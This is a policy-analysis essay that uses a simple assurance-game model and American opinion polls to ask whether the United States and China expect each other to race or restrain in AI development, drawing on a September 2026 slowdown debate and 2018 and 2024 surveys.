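# What surveys show about whether the United States and China expect each other to race in AI

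## How expectations about a rival can keep a race going

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and officials, company executives and journalists often call their competition a race. Racing here means developing more capable AI as fast as possible in order to lead, and accepting less safety or oversight to do so. Restraint means deliberately slowing or limiting development, alone or by agreement. A government can prefer restraint by both countries and still race, because it expects the other country to race and does not want to be the only one holding back. If both governments think this way, the race continues even though both would be better off without it.

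Polls and expert surveys are relevant here because they ask people what they expect the other country to do. Security scholars already rely heavily on such expectations to explain conflict. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection about competition to build AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. In it, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. A government might attack preventively if it fears that its rival will soon be able to disarm it with a first strike, even if such a first strike is technically impossible. Mistaken beliefs could prolong a race in much the same way.

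### The assurance game

In a simple game theory model of the problem, two countries each choose to restrain or to race without first seeing the other's choice. The table gives illustrative payoffs to one of them, "my country". The rival faces the same table with the roles swapped.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **My country restrains** | R = 10 | S = 0 |
| **My country races** | T = 8 | P = 4 |

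Only the order and the relative distances of the numbers matter. In an assurance game, R is greater than T and P is greater than S, so my country does best to match its rival, restraining if the rival restrains (10 against 8) and racing if the rival races (4 against 0). Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can bring down a stag together, but each will settle for a hare if he doubts the other will stay at his post.

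*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), applies this structure to the United States and China and calls it a "trust dilemma". It ranks mutual restraint (R) above racing while the other side restrains (T) because of the dangers of superintelligence. If building it carries a real chance of starting a war, escaping human control or upsetting the builder's own political system, both countries should prefer that nobody build it. The game then has two Nash equilibria, one where both countries restrain and one where both race. In each, neither country can do better by changing only its own choice.

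A race equilibrium is the outcome in which both countries race, and it tends to confirm the beliefs that produced it. Each government expects the other to race, races in response, and then sees the other racing. From the outside, a rival that wants supremacy no matter what looks the same as one that would gladly stop but fears being left behind. A country therefore cannot tell from conduct alone which kind of rival it faces, which is one reason to ask people directly what they expect.

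### How much confidence restraint requires

Nobody needs to be certain that the rival will hold back before restraint becomes the better choice. Let p be the probability that a person gives to the rival's restraint. The expected payoffs are:

- from restraint: pR + (1 − p)S
- from racing: pT + (1 − p)P

Restraint is better when its expected payoff is the larger, which rearranges to

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

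On the left is the advantage of restraining alongside a rival that restrains, weighted by the chance of having such a rival. On the right is the cost of being caught restraining alone, weighted by the chance of that. Solving for p gives the threshold belief, the probability above which restraint pays:

p* = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

With the numbers in the table, p* is 4/(4 + 2), or about 0.67, so restraint becomes worthwhile only when a person thinks the rival is about twice as likely to hold back as to race. If S rises from 0 to 3 and nothing else changes, holding back while the rival races is still worse than racing, but only slightly, and the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 2), or about 0.33.

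A person might rate S that high because they think a country that pauses can catch up later, or that nuclear weapons will protect it in the meantime. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) gives another reason: American restraint could reassure rivals and so reduce the risk of a preventive war, which would be extremely damaging to the United States. On that view, restraint benefits the country that practises it, and looking only at who leads misses a risk of racing.

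The table below shows what someone should do under each set of payoffs, including one with a higher T, if they think the rival is as likely to hold back as to race.

| Payoffs | Threshold belief | Restraint at p = 0.5 | Racing at p = 0.5 | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R = 10, T = 8, P = 4, S = 0 | 0.67 | 5 | 6 | Race |
| R = 10, T = 8, P = 4, S = 3 | 0.33 | 6.5 | 6 | Restrain |
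| R = 10, T = 12, P = 4, S = 0 | None | 5 | 8 | Race |

Setting T at 12 turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Racing now beats restraint by 4 − 2p points, where p is the probability that the rival restrains. That advantage ranges from 2 points if the rival is certain to restrain to 4 points if it is certain to race. The threshold formula gives a value of 2, which no probability can reach, so restraint is never the better choice. Reassuring someone with these payoffs about China's intentions would make winning look easier but would not change their choice to race.

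Two people could agree on every question about China and still want opposite policies, because the gap between T = 8 and T = 12 can come entirely from a disagreement about the technology. Suppose being the sole racer is worth 12 if all goes well and 0 if the AI causes a disaster. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in three values T at 8 and is in an assurance game. Someone who puts it below one in six values T above 10 and is in a prisoner's dilemma.

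All of this assumes that the rival's choice does not depend on one's own. Governments can often watch each other and respond, which changes the calculation even when T is 12. If the rival is certain to race whenever my country does, my country cannot get the payoff of 12, and racing yields 4. Restraint yields 10 if the rival also holds back and 0 if it does not, so restraint is the better choice when the chance of a matching response exceeds 0.4. The decision therefore depends on what my country expects the rival to do if my country holds back.

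*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and American leaders think there is a 20% chance that China will build it instead if they refrain. The figure is illustrative, and whether Americans or their officials believe anything close to it is an empirical question. A reader who thinks the true figure is nearer 90% will find the example much less persuasive.

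A survey that measures only beliefs about what a rival will do therefore can't show what people would choose. If a poll found that Americans think China has a 50% chance of holding back, that result would be compatible with every row of the table above. Pollsters would also have to learn how bad those Americans think it would be to hold back alone, and how good they think it would be to win.

### What a survey can ask

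Few pollsters design questions to measure the terms in a game theory model, so anyone using their surveys has to match the questions to the model afterwards. Five kinds of question are relevant, and the wordings here are illustrations.

| Kind of question | Example | Bearing on the game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standing | Which country is ahead in AI? | Indirect: may affect how a person values T and S |
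| Intention | Does China want to dominate AI? | The rival's payoffs, as the respondent sees them |
| Conditional conduct | If the US slowed down, would China slow down too? | The chance that restraint meets restraint |
| Compliance | If both countries signed a treaty, would China keep to it? | The chance of restraint once an agreement exists |
| Own preference | Should the US slow down? | The respondent's choice, with beliefs and payoffs mixed together |

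News reports often confuse the questions of who is ahead in AI, what a country intends, and what it would do if its rival paused. A belief that China is ahead, for instance, is not a forecast of what China would do if the United States paused. It might make a pause look more dangerous, since the United States would fall further behind, or it might make the race look less worth winning. Intentions are somewhat more relevant, but a government can badly want to lead in AI and still prefer joint restraint to a race in which both sides sacrifice safety.

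Expectations about conditional conduct and compliance come closest to p, and the two can differ. One person might expect China to ignore a voluntary American slowdown but honour a treaty with inspections, while another might expect the Chinese government to sign any treaty and then cheat. The doubt about cheating has a technical basis. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI overlap so heavily that checking compliance would require intrusive access to a country's military and economic secrets.

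A respondent's own preference is probably the easiest of the five to ask about and the hardest to interpret. A person may favour restraint because they trust the rival, because they fear the technology so much that trust hardly matters, or because they oppose AI for reasons unrelated to China, such as jobs.

The word "race" is ambiguous. Kreps and colleagues wrote their papers without a common definition of it, and their editors note that Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, in another article, count five separate races between the two countries. A respondent who agrees that there is an AI race may be thinking of chips, weapons, commercial sales or superintelligence. Respondents may also not answer such questions candidly.

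A second-order belief is a belief about what the other side believes, such as an American's estimate of how likely Chinese officials think the United States is to show restraint. These beliefs matter because a country that would prefer joint restraint will still race if it expects its rival to race. Predicting what it will do therefore requires knowing what it expects as well as what it wants.

Public rhetoric can also affect a race by shaping what each country thinks the other believes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the idea of an AI race takes hold. American officials who speak of a race in order to win support at home are also telling Chinese officials what to expect.

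### The slowdown debate of September 2026

In September 2026 these questions moved from academic papers to the centre of American politics. Early that month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On Saturday 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that investing in safety was no longer enough and that developers had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed. The four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

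The next day, the replies from Washington focused on China. President Trump said that the United States was leading China in AI and should stay ahead, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called losing that lead a national security threat. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports both remarks. It also reports Amodei's condition that democracies should slow down only as far as they could while preserving American firms' lead over China. In the game, this condition raises S by limiting what the United States would lose if China kept racing, so restraint could make sense to more people.

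Chinese officials objected to China being given as the reason to move fast on AI. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said on 14 September that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would hamper the global governance of AI. Chen also quotes Xin Qiang, a scholar of American affairs at Fudan University, who said that Americans worry China would catch up even faster if the United States slowed down. This is a second-order belief, a belief about what Americans believe, and Trump's and Johnson's remarks suggest it was fair.

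On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal left out American export controls on chips (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Trump was due to host China's president, Xi Jinping, later that month, and fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). On 24 September, China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had just held their first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

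Xi's state visit ended on 25 September with two agreements on AI. The governments set up a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another round due in November, and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. The American and Chinese statements, which appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". Neither passage commits anyone to slow or limit development. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found that public statements still did not specify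 who would staff it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In an interview afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself. This agreement limits how the two countries use AI but not how fast they develop it. Bessent also argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to keep their technological lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Earlier that week the Commerce Department had further tightened China's access to advanced chips, and the dispute over export controls remained unresolved after the meeting (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December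 at the G20 summit in Miami.

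## Three readings of the polls

There are at least three ways to read a poll showing that Americans distrust China on AI. Perhaps the public is right, and China would exploit any American slowdown. Perhaps the public is wrong, or is repeating what politicians and companies have told it, in which case talk of a race may help cause one. Or perhaps the poll did not measure what people expect China to do. The first two views have prominent defenders, who rely mostly on what governments have said and done and hardly at all on surveys.

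### Distrust as sound judgement

The American officials who opposed a slowdown in September 2026 all cited China, but their reasons differ in ways that affect how to interpret a poll.

House Speaker Mike Johnson gave the simplest reading. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he told CNN on 13 September, according to ChinaTechNews' *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). Two days later he repeated that a moratorium would cost the United States its edge. But he also said that AI companies should slow down if they wanted to, and that Trump and Xi needed to "make commitments to one another", as Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reports. These remarks are hard to reconcile, since China could catch up as easily during a voluntary slowdown as during a compulsory one. They suggest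 that Johnson objects to Congress stopping American firms while China carries on, but might accept restraint that China shared.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stresses how much the United States would lose by falling behind. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Anyone who believes this would need to be nearly certain that China will hold back before supporting US restraint. With the illustrative payoffs that gave a threshold belief of 0.67, lowering the value of restraining alone from 0 to −20 raises the threshold to 0.92.

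According to Guancha's *美财长大放厥词* (2026), a Chinese report of Bessent's June speech, he also said that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, and that the United States therefore had to stay ahead. If he is right, an American slowdown would weaken China's reason to hold back. In November he said the two countries would keep competing while working together to reduce risks, partly by sharing methods for testing AI models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

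President Trump treats the American lead as a reason in itself not to slow down. On 13 September he told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", and he suggested that winning would help deal with the technology's risks (ChinaTechNews' *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026)). On 26 September, the day after Xi's state visit ended, he said the country would not be "putting on brakes" and that he would rather not cooperate with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said (ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). That reason would still apply if China had already agreed to stop. Good evidence that China would match an American pause might therefore answer Johnson's objection but not Trump's.

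In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire explains why China would exploit American restraint, which none of the three did in these remarks. McGuire led AI policy toward China on President Biden's National Security Council and wrote the essay before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. He grants that the two countries share an interest in keeping AI-designed biological weapons away from terrorists. But he thinks the Chinese government worries far more about falling further behind the United States, which it trails by about eight months and believes it can catch.

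McGuire cites the only official AI safety dialogue under Biden, held in 2024, to which the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about chip export controls. He also cites China's record on arms control. China has long refused substantive agreements with the United States, he writes, and has a poor record of keeping the commitments it does make. Its military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. Its leaders also haven't lived through anything like the Cuban missile crisis, which led Washington and Moscow to sign their first nuclear agreements within nine months. McGuire concludes that China is very unlikely to accept real limits on its AI, that nobody could verify such limits, and that China would probably break them.

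Even so, he thinks China's conduct could change. He argues that tighter export controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months, and that Chinese leaders would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it and fear detection enough to comply. But Chinese officials would see the pressure long before they saw any offer of restraint.

McGuire's evidence from the 2024 dialogue is also weaker than it looks. A government that believed the United States was trying to win would also complain about export controls, whatever it thought about safety. McGuire predicted that nuclear weapons would probably be the only military capability for which both countries would give up the advantages of AI, but the November understanding on keeping humans in military decisions goes somewhat further.

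The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, sets out an argument that he often hears when he talks to people about AI safety. It has four steps:

1. The United States must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control.
2. It cannot slow down unless China does.
3. China will not slow down.
4. So the United States cannot slow down.

Thompson reports this reasoning without endorsing it. The first two steps describe someone in an assurance game. The second step is less obvious than it seems, because American labs are ahead. If the danger is a machine that nobody can control, an American pause would postpone it by roughly the time China needs to catch up, even if China never slowed down. To reject a pause for this reason, a person has to think that losing to China is about as bad as losing control of AI, or that the delay would be too short to justify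 what the United States would give up.

The third step is ambiguous. "China will not slow down" could mean that China won't slow down first, or that it would keep racing even if the United States stopped. Only the second meaning supports the conclusion, and pollsters would have to ask about it directly.

### Talk of a race may help to create one

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung doubt that China is racing. They write that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people and organisations linked to the United States had created and spread almost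 all of the story that China is in such a race. The three write that some of those people probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have privileged information and an interest in competitive policies.

Their title refers to three risks of provoking China into a race that it has not yet joined. The United States might lose, the competition might cause a war, or both countries might lose control of what they build. For the last risk, the paper relies on a large 2023 expert poll, in which 40% of the AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That figure is relevant to how dangerous the technology is, and therefore to whether joint restraint is better than winning. The paper cites no polls on China's intentions and argues instead from China's public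 behaviour.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that winning the race would make the world safer because a country with a healthy lead could use part of that lead to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Rendall and his co-authors reply that this plan assumes China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that an American government would choose to use its lead for safety.

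Talk alone could start a race. The analyst Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, calls the contest to build human-level AI first "a self-fulfilling prophecy". He fears what might happen if leaders in Beijing or Washington came to believe that the other country was ahead. If Chinese leaders thought that American companies were close to building such a system with chips made in Taiwan, they might take action against Taiwan that they would not otherwise have considered. He thinks the risk grows when the leading labs keep their work secret, cooperate closely with their governments and have no dialogue with the other side.

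Chinese officials have been calling for rules on AI for years. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a July memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents a collection of Chinese statements as evidence of a desire to coordinate. The institute is an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, warned at Davos in January 2025 against "reckless competition among countries". Zhang Jun, then ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. Xi said in July 2026 that countries had to keep improving their safeguards against loss of control. Some scientists go further, including Yi Zeng, who helps lead China's AI safety institute. He has warned of human extinction and signed a 2023 call to pause giant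 AI experiments.

MIRI chose these statements to show that China is willing to engage, so they aren't evidence of how common such views are among Chinese officials. The officials ask for rules, monitoring and coordination, but none promises that China will slow its development or describes what China would do if the United States slowed down first. Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that both presidents seemed uninterested in a slowdown by mid-September 2026. The two sides also want different kinds of agreement. Several of the Chinese statements call for a framework under the United Nations, while Johnson rejects a transnational agency to regulate AI.

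China's willingness to talk is weak evidence for any one camp's view, because each camp can explain it. MIRI sees it as a wish to coordinate, Bessent attributes it to the American lead, and McGuire thinks China hopes to gain access to the technology it needs to catch up. More speeches would not help to choose between these explanations, but a concession such as opening a Chinese lab to foreign inspectors would, because a government that only wanted chips would be reluctant to make it.

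It is also unclear why China has not been racing, if it hasn't. Thompson asked a dozen experts about China and AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told him that Xi sees AI mainly as a way to improve a huge range of industries, whereas Americans judge every development by whether human-level AI is close. That supports the view that China has a different goal. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who calls himself an outlier, thinks Chinese firms take human-level AI more seriously than most people believe. He says they see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American work on alignment and security. Thompson also cites a leaked transcript from May 2026 in which Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, comes across as committed to building human-level AI.

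China is also well behind in computing power. If a shortage of chips is holding it back, its present conduct is a poor guide to what it would do once it had enough chips, or once an American pause let it catch up. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung would need to show that China is unwilling to race, but most of their evidence is equally consistent with China being unable to.

Part of their advice makes sense even if they are wrong about this. They want the United States to share its solutions to alignment problems, as it shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so sharing these solutions can be worthwhile even without confidence that the rival will slow down.

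The evidence that American pessimism is shallow is weaker. Thompson writes that many very intelligent people around the AI industry have told him they are not China experts and then defended an American strategy that depends on what China will do. People who know so little about China might give up their view easily, or they might cling to it, as people often do with beliefs that suit their politics or their employer. An anecdote isn't enough to tell which.

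### What the questions leave out

A sceptic could reject both accounts on the grounds that existing surveys do not measure strategic expectations. No group of researchers clearly holds this view, so it is best treated as an argument rather than an established position.

In a Politico Poll from September 2026, many respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Two people could both find it unacceptable for different reasons. One might expect China to keep racing but would gladly accept a joint slowdown. The other might expect China to slow down too and want to use the opening to win. New information about China could change only the first person's mind.

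Mentioning the danger of falling behind also encourages respondents to imagine a slowdown that China does not match, because the United States falls behind only if its rivals slow down less than it does. Their answers may be a fair guide to how bad they think it would be for the United States to slow down alone, but they don't measure how likely respondents think that is.

An AP-NORC poll published in October asked how important it was for the government to compete with China on AI, along with goals such as protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A person might rate competition as unimportant because they trust China, think the American lead is safe, or don't care who wins.

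The same problem affects general questions about trust. Someone may distrust the Chinese government because of spying, trade or human rights, and still expect it to slow AI down to protect its own control, so widespread distrust does not necessarily show that Americans expect China to race. This is equally a problem for anyone who calls the public too pessimistic, because they would have to find out what people expect China to do before they could show that those expectations are wrong.

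Taken too far, the argument would exclude useful evidence. A survey question can be informative without matching a term in a game-theory model. For example, it would be useful to know if people who distrust China were much more opposed to a slowdown, even without a measured probability. A single well-designed survey that asked people directly how China would respond to an American pause would also weaken the argument. And the argument applies only to surveys. Trump's stated reasons for racing and the Chinese government's appeals for global rules are a different kind of evidence, and they may not be sincere.

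### Where the readings part

The most basic disagreement is about what each side expects the other to do. Surveys can show whether Americans and Chinese people both expect the worst of each other, but not whether that distrust is warranted, since that depends on how the two governments would behave in a situation that has not arisen. The case that the distrust is mistaken would be much stronger if most people in each country said they would support restraint that the other side matched, and most also expected the other side to refuse.

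Expectations matter only if the public's preferences fit an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Johnson's preferences seem to fit one, but Trump's do not. People might also favour slowing down even if China kept going, a possibility neither camp discusses much. In that case, the public could distrust China deeply, and be right to, without giving that distrust as a reason to race.

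The officials, company leaders and researchers who make the decisions may also think differently from the public. The "not a China expert" disclaimers that Thompson heard came from people around the AI industry. Polls of the public could make restraint look easier or harder than it is, depending on whether these decision-makers are more or less pessimistic than ordinary Americans.

We can test whether pessimism is shallow by looking at whether people's expectations change, and why. People who have weighed the evidence on China should change their answers only when they learn something relevant, while people repeating a slogan might change them whenever politicians change what they say. McGuire and Triolo both think American policy can change China's behaviour, but McGuire would apply more pressure, while Triolo thinks the pressure is what makes the race dangerous.

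All of this depends on whether the survey questions measure what respondents expect. A respondent asked what China would do may instead report how they feel about China, or give an answer they think the interviewer will find acceptable. In either case, the results could look like deep distrust of China's conduct even if respondents had never thought about what China would do.

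## What Americans expect China to do

Pollsters have rarely asked Americans what China would do if the United States held back on AI. Two surveys included similar questions. In a 2024 poll, voters said how far they trusted the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. In a 2018 survey, adults estimated the chance that the two countries could cooperate on particular AI problems. No known American poll from 2025 or 2026 covers whether China would slow down if the United States did, or whether China would keep an AI agreement. American politicians argued over these points in September 2026 with almost no evidence of what the public expected.

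### Trust in China to keep an agreement

The 2024 question comes from America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat*. The polling firm McLaughlin & Associates ran the survey with Gingrich360, the company of former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich, and interviewed 2,000 registered voters online between 11 and 14 May 2024. The pollsters asked voters how far they trusted the Chinese Communist Party to keep to any future international agreements that limited AI development. Voters could answer a great deal, somewhat, none or don't know.

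| Voters | A great deal or some trust (%) | No trust (%) | Don't know (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 17 | 74 | 9 |
| Republicans | 13 | 82 | 5 |
| Independents | 14 | 74 | 12 |
| Democrats | 24 | 66 | 9 |
| Baby boomers and older | 6 | 89 | 5 |
| Generation X | 12 | 83 | 5 |
| Millennials | 23 | 65 | 12 |
| Generation Z | 49 | 30 | 20 |

Most Democrats and most Republicans distrusted the Chinese Communist Party. Trust varied far more by age than by political party, and in Generation Z more voters trusted the Chinese Communist Party than did not. Voters under 30 made up 15% of the sample, or about 300 people, so the figures for Generation Z are rough, but the 59-point gap between the youngest and oldest voters is much too large to be due to chance.

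The project's summary gives the result as "3-in-4 Americans do not trust China to comply", although the question was about the Chinese Communist Party. The difference probably matters, because a question about "China" might make respondents think of the Chinese people as well as the government, and so answer less negatively. EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* reports that in a survey from autumn 2026, Americans of all political affiliations viewed the party and government negatively but the Chinese people favourably.

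The pollsters did not try both wordings, so their results don't show how much milder the answers would have been. The difference could be small. In the American Compass AI and China Survey of May 2026, 70% of voters agreed that the party controls both China's private companies and its military, and people who believe that would probably give the same answer whichever name they heard. Naming the party is also accurate, since its leaders would decide whether China kept an agreement.

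The answer choices may have mattered as much as the name. Voters with a little trust in the party had to pick either "somewhat" or "none". When the Lowy Institute's *Trust in China* (2026) gave Australians a fourth option in 2025, 41% said they did not trust China very much to act responsibly in the world and 38% said they did not trust it at all. Without the fourth option, many of the 41% would presumably have joined the 38%. The American figure of 74% therefore probably includes both people who are sure China would cheat and people who only suspect it would.

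The pollsters also primed voters earlier in the survey by telling them that slowing American AI could make China and the Chinese Communist Party the world leader, and asking whether that was a bigger danger than rapid development at home. America's New Majority Project advises readers that the threat of Chinese leadership "can soften support for restrictions", so it had a use in mind for the results. These problems make 74% an unreliable estimate, but distrust outnumbered trust by more than four to one, and wording alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

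### The chance of cooperation

Researchers at the University of Oxford, whose group is now called GovAI, conducted the 2018 survey. Its sample of 2,000 represented American adults, not just registered voters. According to GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*, the researchers showed each person three AI problems, picked at random from five, and asked about each one, "how likely is it that the U.S. and China can cooperate?" The seven possible answers ranged from a less than 5% chance to a more than 95% chance.

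GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* assigned each answer a number near the middle of its range and averaged the results. The averages ran from 40% for preventing intrusive surveillance to 48% for making AI safe and aligned with human values, but individual answers varied widely. The table combines the seven answer choices into three.

| Problem | Chance below 40% (% of respondents) | 40–60% | Above 60% | Don't know |
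| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Making AI safe and aligned with human values | 32 | 26 | 28 | 13 |
| Preventing AI cyber attacks | 37 | 24 | 25 | 14 |
| Banning lethal autonomous weapons | 37 | 24 | 23 | 16 |
| Supporting people who lose jobs to automation | 44 | 23 | 19 | 14 |
| Preventing intrusive AI surveillance | 45 | 22 | 18 | 15 |

On every problem, more people thought cooperation was unlikely than likely. Roughly a quarter chose the middle answer, and some of them may have meant that they didn't know. The GovAI researchers attributed the low figure for surveillance to the two countries' different positions on human rights. That doesn't explain why people were nearly as doubtful about cooperation on supporting displaced workers. Perhaps they saw no need for the two governments to act together, since each could support its own workers.

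The questionnaire also gave respondents reason to expect rivalry, because it showed everyone a passage about the start of an "AI arms race" between the two countries before asking about cooperation. In answer to a separate question, 48% of respondents put the likelihood of a US–China arms race above 60%, and only 16% put it below 40%.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the answers on safe and aligned AI were estimates of whether China would hold back. With the payoffs that gave a threshold belief of 0.67, somewhere between 13% and 28% of respondents would be confident enough to prefer restraint. The range is wide because the threshold falls within the "60–80%" answer. If holding back alone were less damaging and the threshold were 0.33, at least 54% would be confident enough. The same expectations could therefore lead either a minority or a majority to prefer restraint, depending on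 how bad people think it would be to hold back alone.

None of the five problems involved slowing AI development. A respondent could also say that the two countries "can" cooperate and still expect both governments to refuse.

### How both answers can be true

Somebody could reasonably see a 48% chance that China would cooperate on AI safety research and only a 10% chance that it would comply with a limit on development. Joint research on keeping AI under control could help China whatever the United States did, so China would have little reason to cheat. But a country that secretly broke a limit on development might gain a large lead.

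Answers about cooperation and trust can also differ because signing an agreement and complying with it are separate steps. A person who thinks China has a 50% chance of signing a treaty, and a 20% chance of complying if it signs, sees only a 10% chance of a working treaty. That person might think of the signing when asked about cooperation and answer 50%, but would think of compliance when asked about trust and answer "none".

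The different answer scales could produce the same pattern even if both surveys had asked about the same thing. If three-quarters of voters gave China a 30% chance of complying and the rest gave it 90%, the average would be 45%, in the middle of the GovAI range, but most voters would probably still tell a pollster that they did not trust China. The 2024 question also didn't mention inspections, and someone with no trust in the Chinese Communist Party might still expect it to comply if inspectors were likely to catch it cheating.

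Both surveys are also old. The GovAI researchers introduced AI to respondents in 2018 with examples such as blocking spam email and playing computer games. Few people then would have been thinking of the systems that Anthropic's chief executive wanted to slow in 2026.

A different problem with the 2024 poll is that it was taken when American feeling towards China was at about its lowest. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports that, on a scale from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive), Americans rated China at an average of 26 in August 2024, the lowest on record, and 39 in July 2026. The share with confidence in President Xi Jinping to do the right thing in world affairs doubled between 2023 and March 2026, though only to 17%, according to *Americans grow a bit friendlier toward China* (Axios, 2026). If trust in China on AI has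 also risen, fewer than 74% of voters would now say they have none. But it may not have risen, since people can warm to a country without expecting it to give up a strategic advantage.

### The question missing from recent polls

Pollsters asked many questions about AI and China in 2026, but none of the published questions covered how China would respond if the United States held back. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked which country was more advanced in AI and how important it was for the United States to lead. In the AP-NORC poll reported by Ortutay and Sanders, slightly under half of adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to compete with China.

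Other pollsters made respondents choose between safety and the American lead, both in the Politico Poll that Goddard summarised and in an April survey described in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). Neither question covered what China would do.

Fox News (2026) came closer in May by asking whether the United States should coordinate AI rules with other countries. 51% of voters favoured coordination and 49% preferred that the country act independently. Six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, while six in ten Republicans preferred acting independently. Some of those who wanted to act independently may have expected China to break any shared rules, but others may dislike international rules in general or may not have been thinking about China.

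The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, which regularly polls Americans on foreign policy, ran two surveys in which it could have asked whether they expect China to show restraint on AI. Its July survey included questions on both AI and China, but the AI results published in *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks* (El Baz and Bach, 2026) are about regulation, threats and benefits. *Survey of American Public Opinion on China* (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, 2026) describes an autumn survey entirely about China, run with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Ipsos questioned 1,022 adults between 25 September and 5 October, starting on the day Xi's state visit ended. The findings that EconoTimes reports from this survey cover China's ambitions, its sources of influence and the goals of American policy, but not Chinese restraint on AI.

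Pollsters may have asked a suitable question without publishing the results, because they often hold some back. Pew Research Center notes that its June survey included questions that are not in the published results.

Refusals to answer such questions don't explain the gap, since between 84% and 86% of those asked in 2018 gave a probability for cooperation with China. But many answers about how China would respond to an American slowdown would be guesses, because predicting this requires some knowledge of both AI and relations between the two countries. Montanaro (2026) reports in *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* that only 42% of Americans follow news about those relations at least somewhat closely. In the July survey described by El Baz and Bach, 40% said they did not know enough about AI to weigh its risks and benefits.

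Until someone asks, House Speaker Mike Johnson's claim that China would overtake a United States that paused cannot be treated as the public's view.

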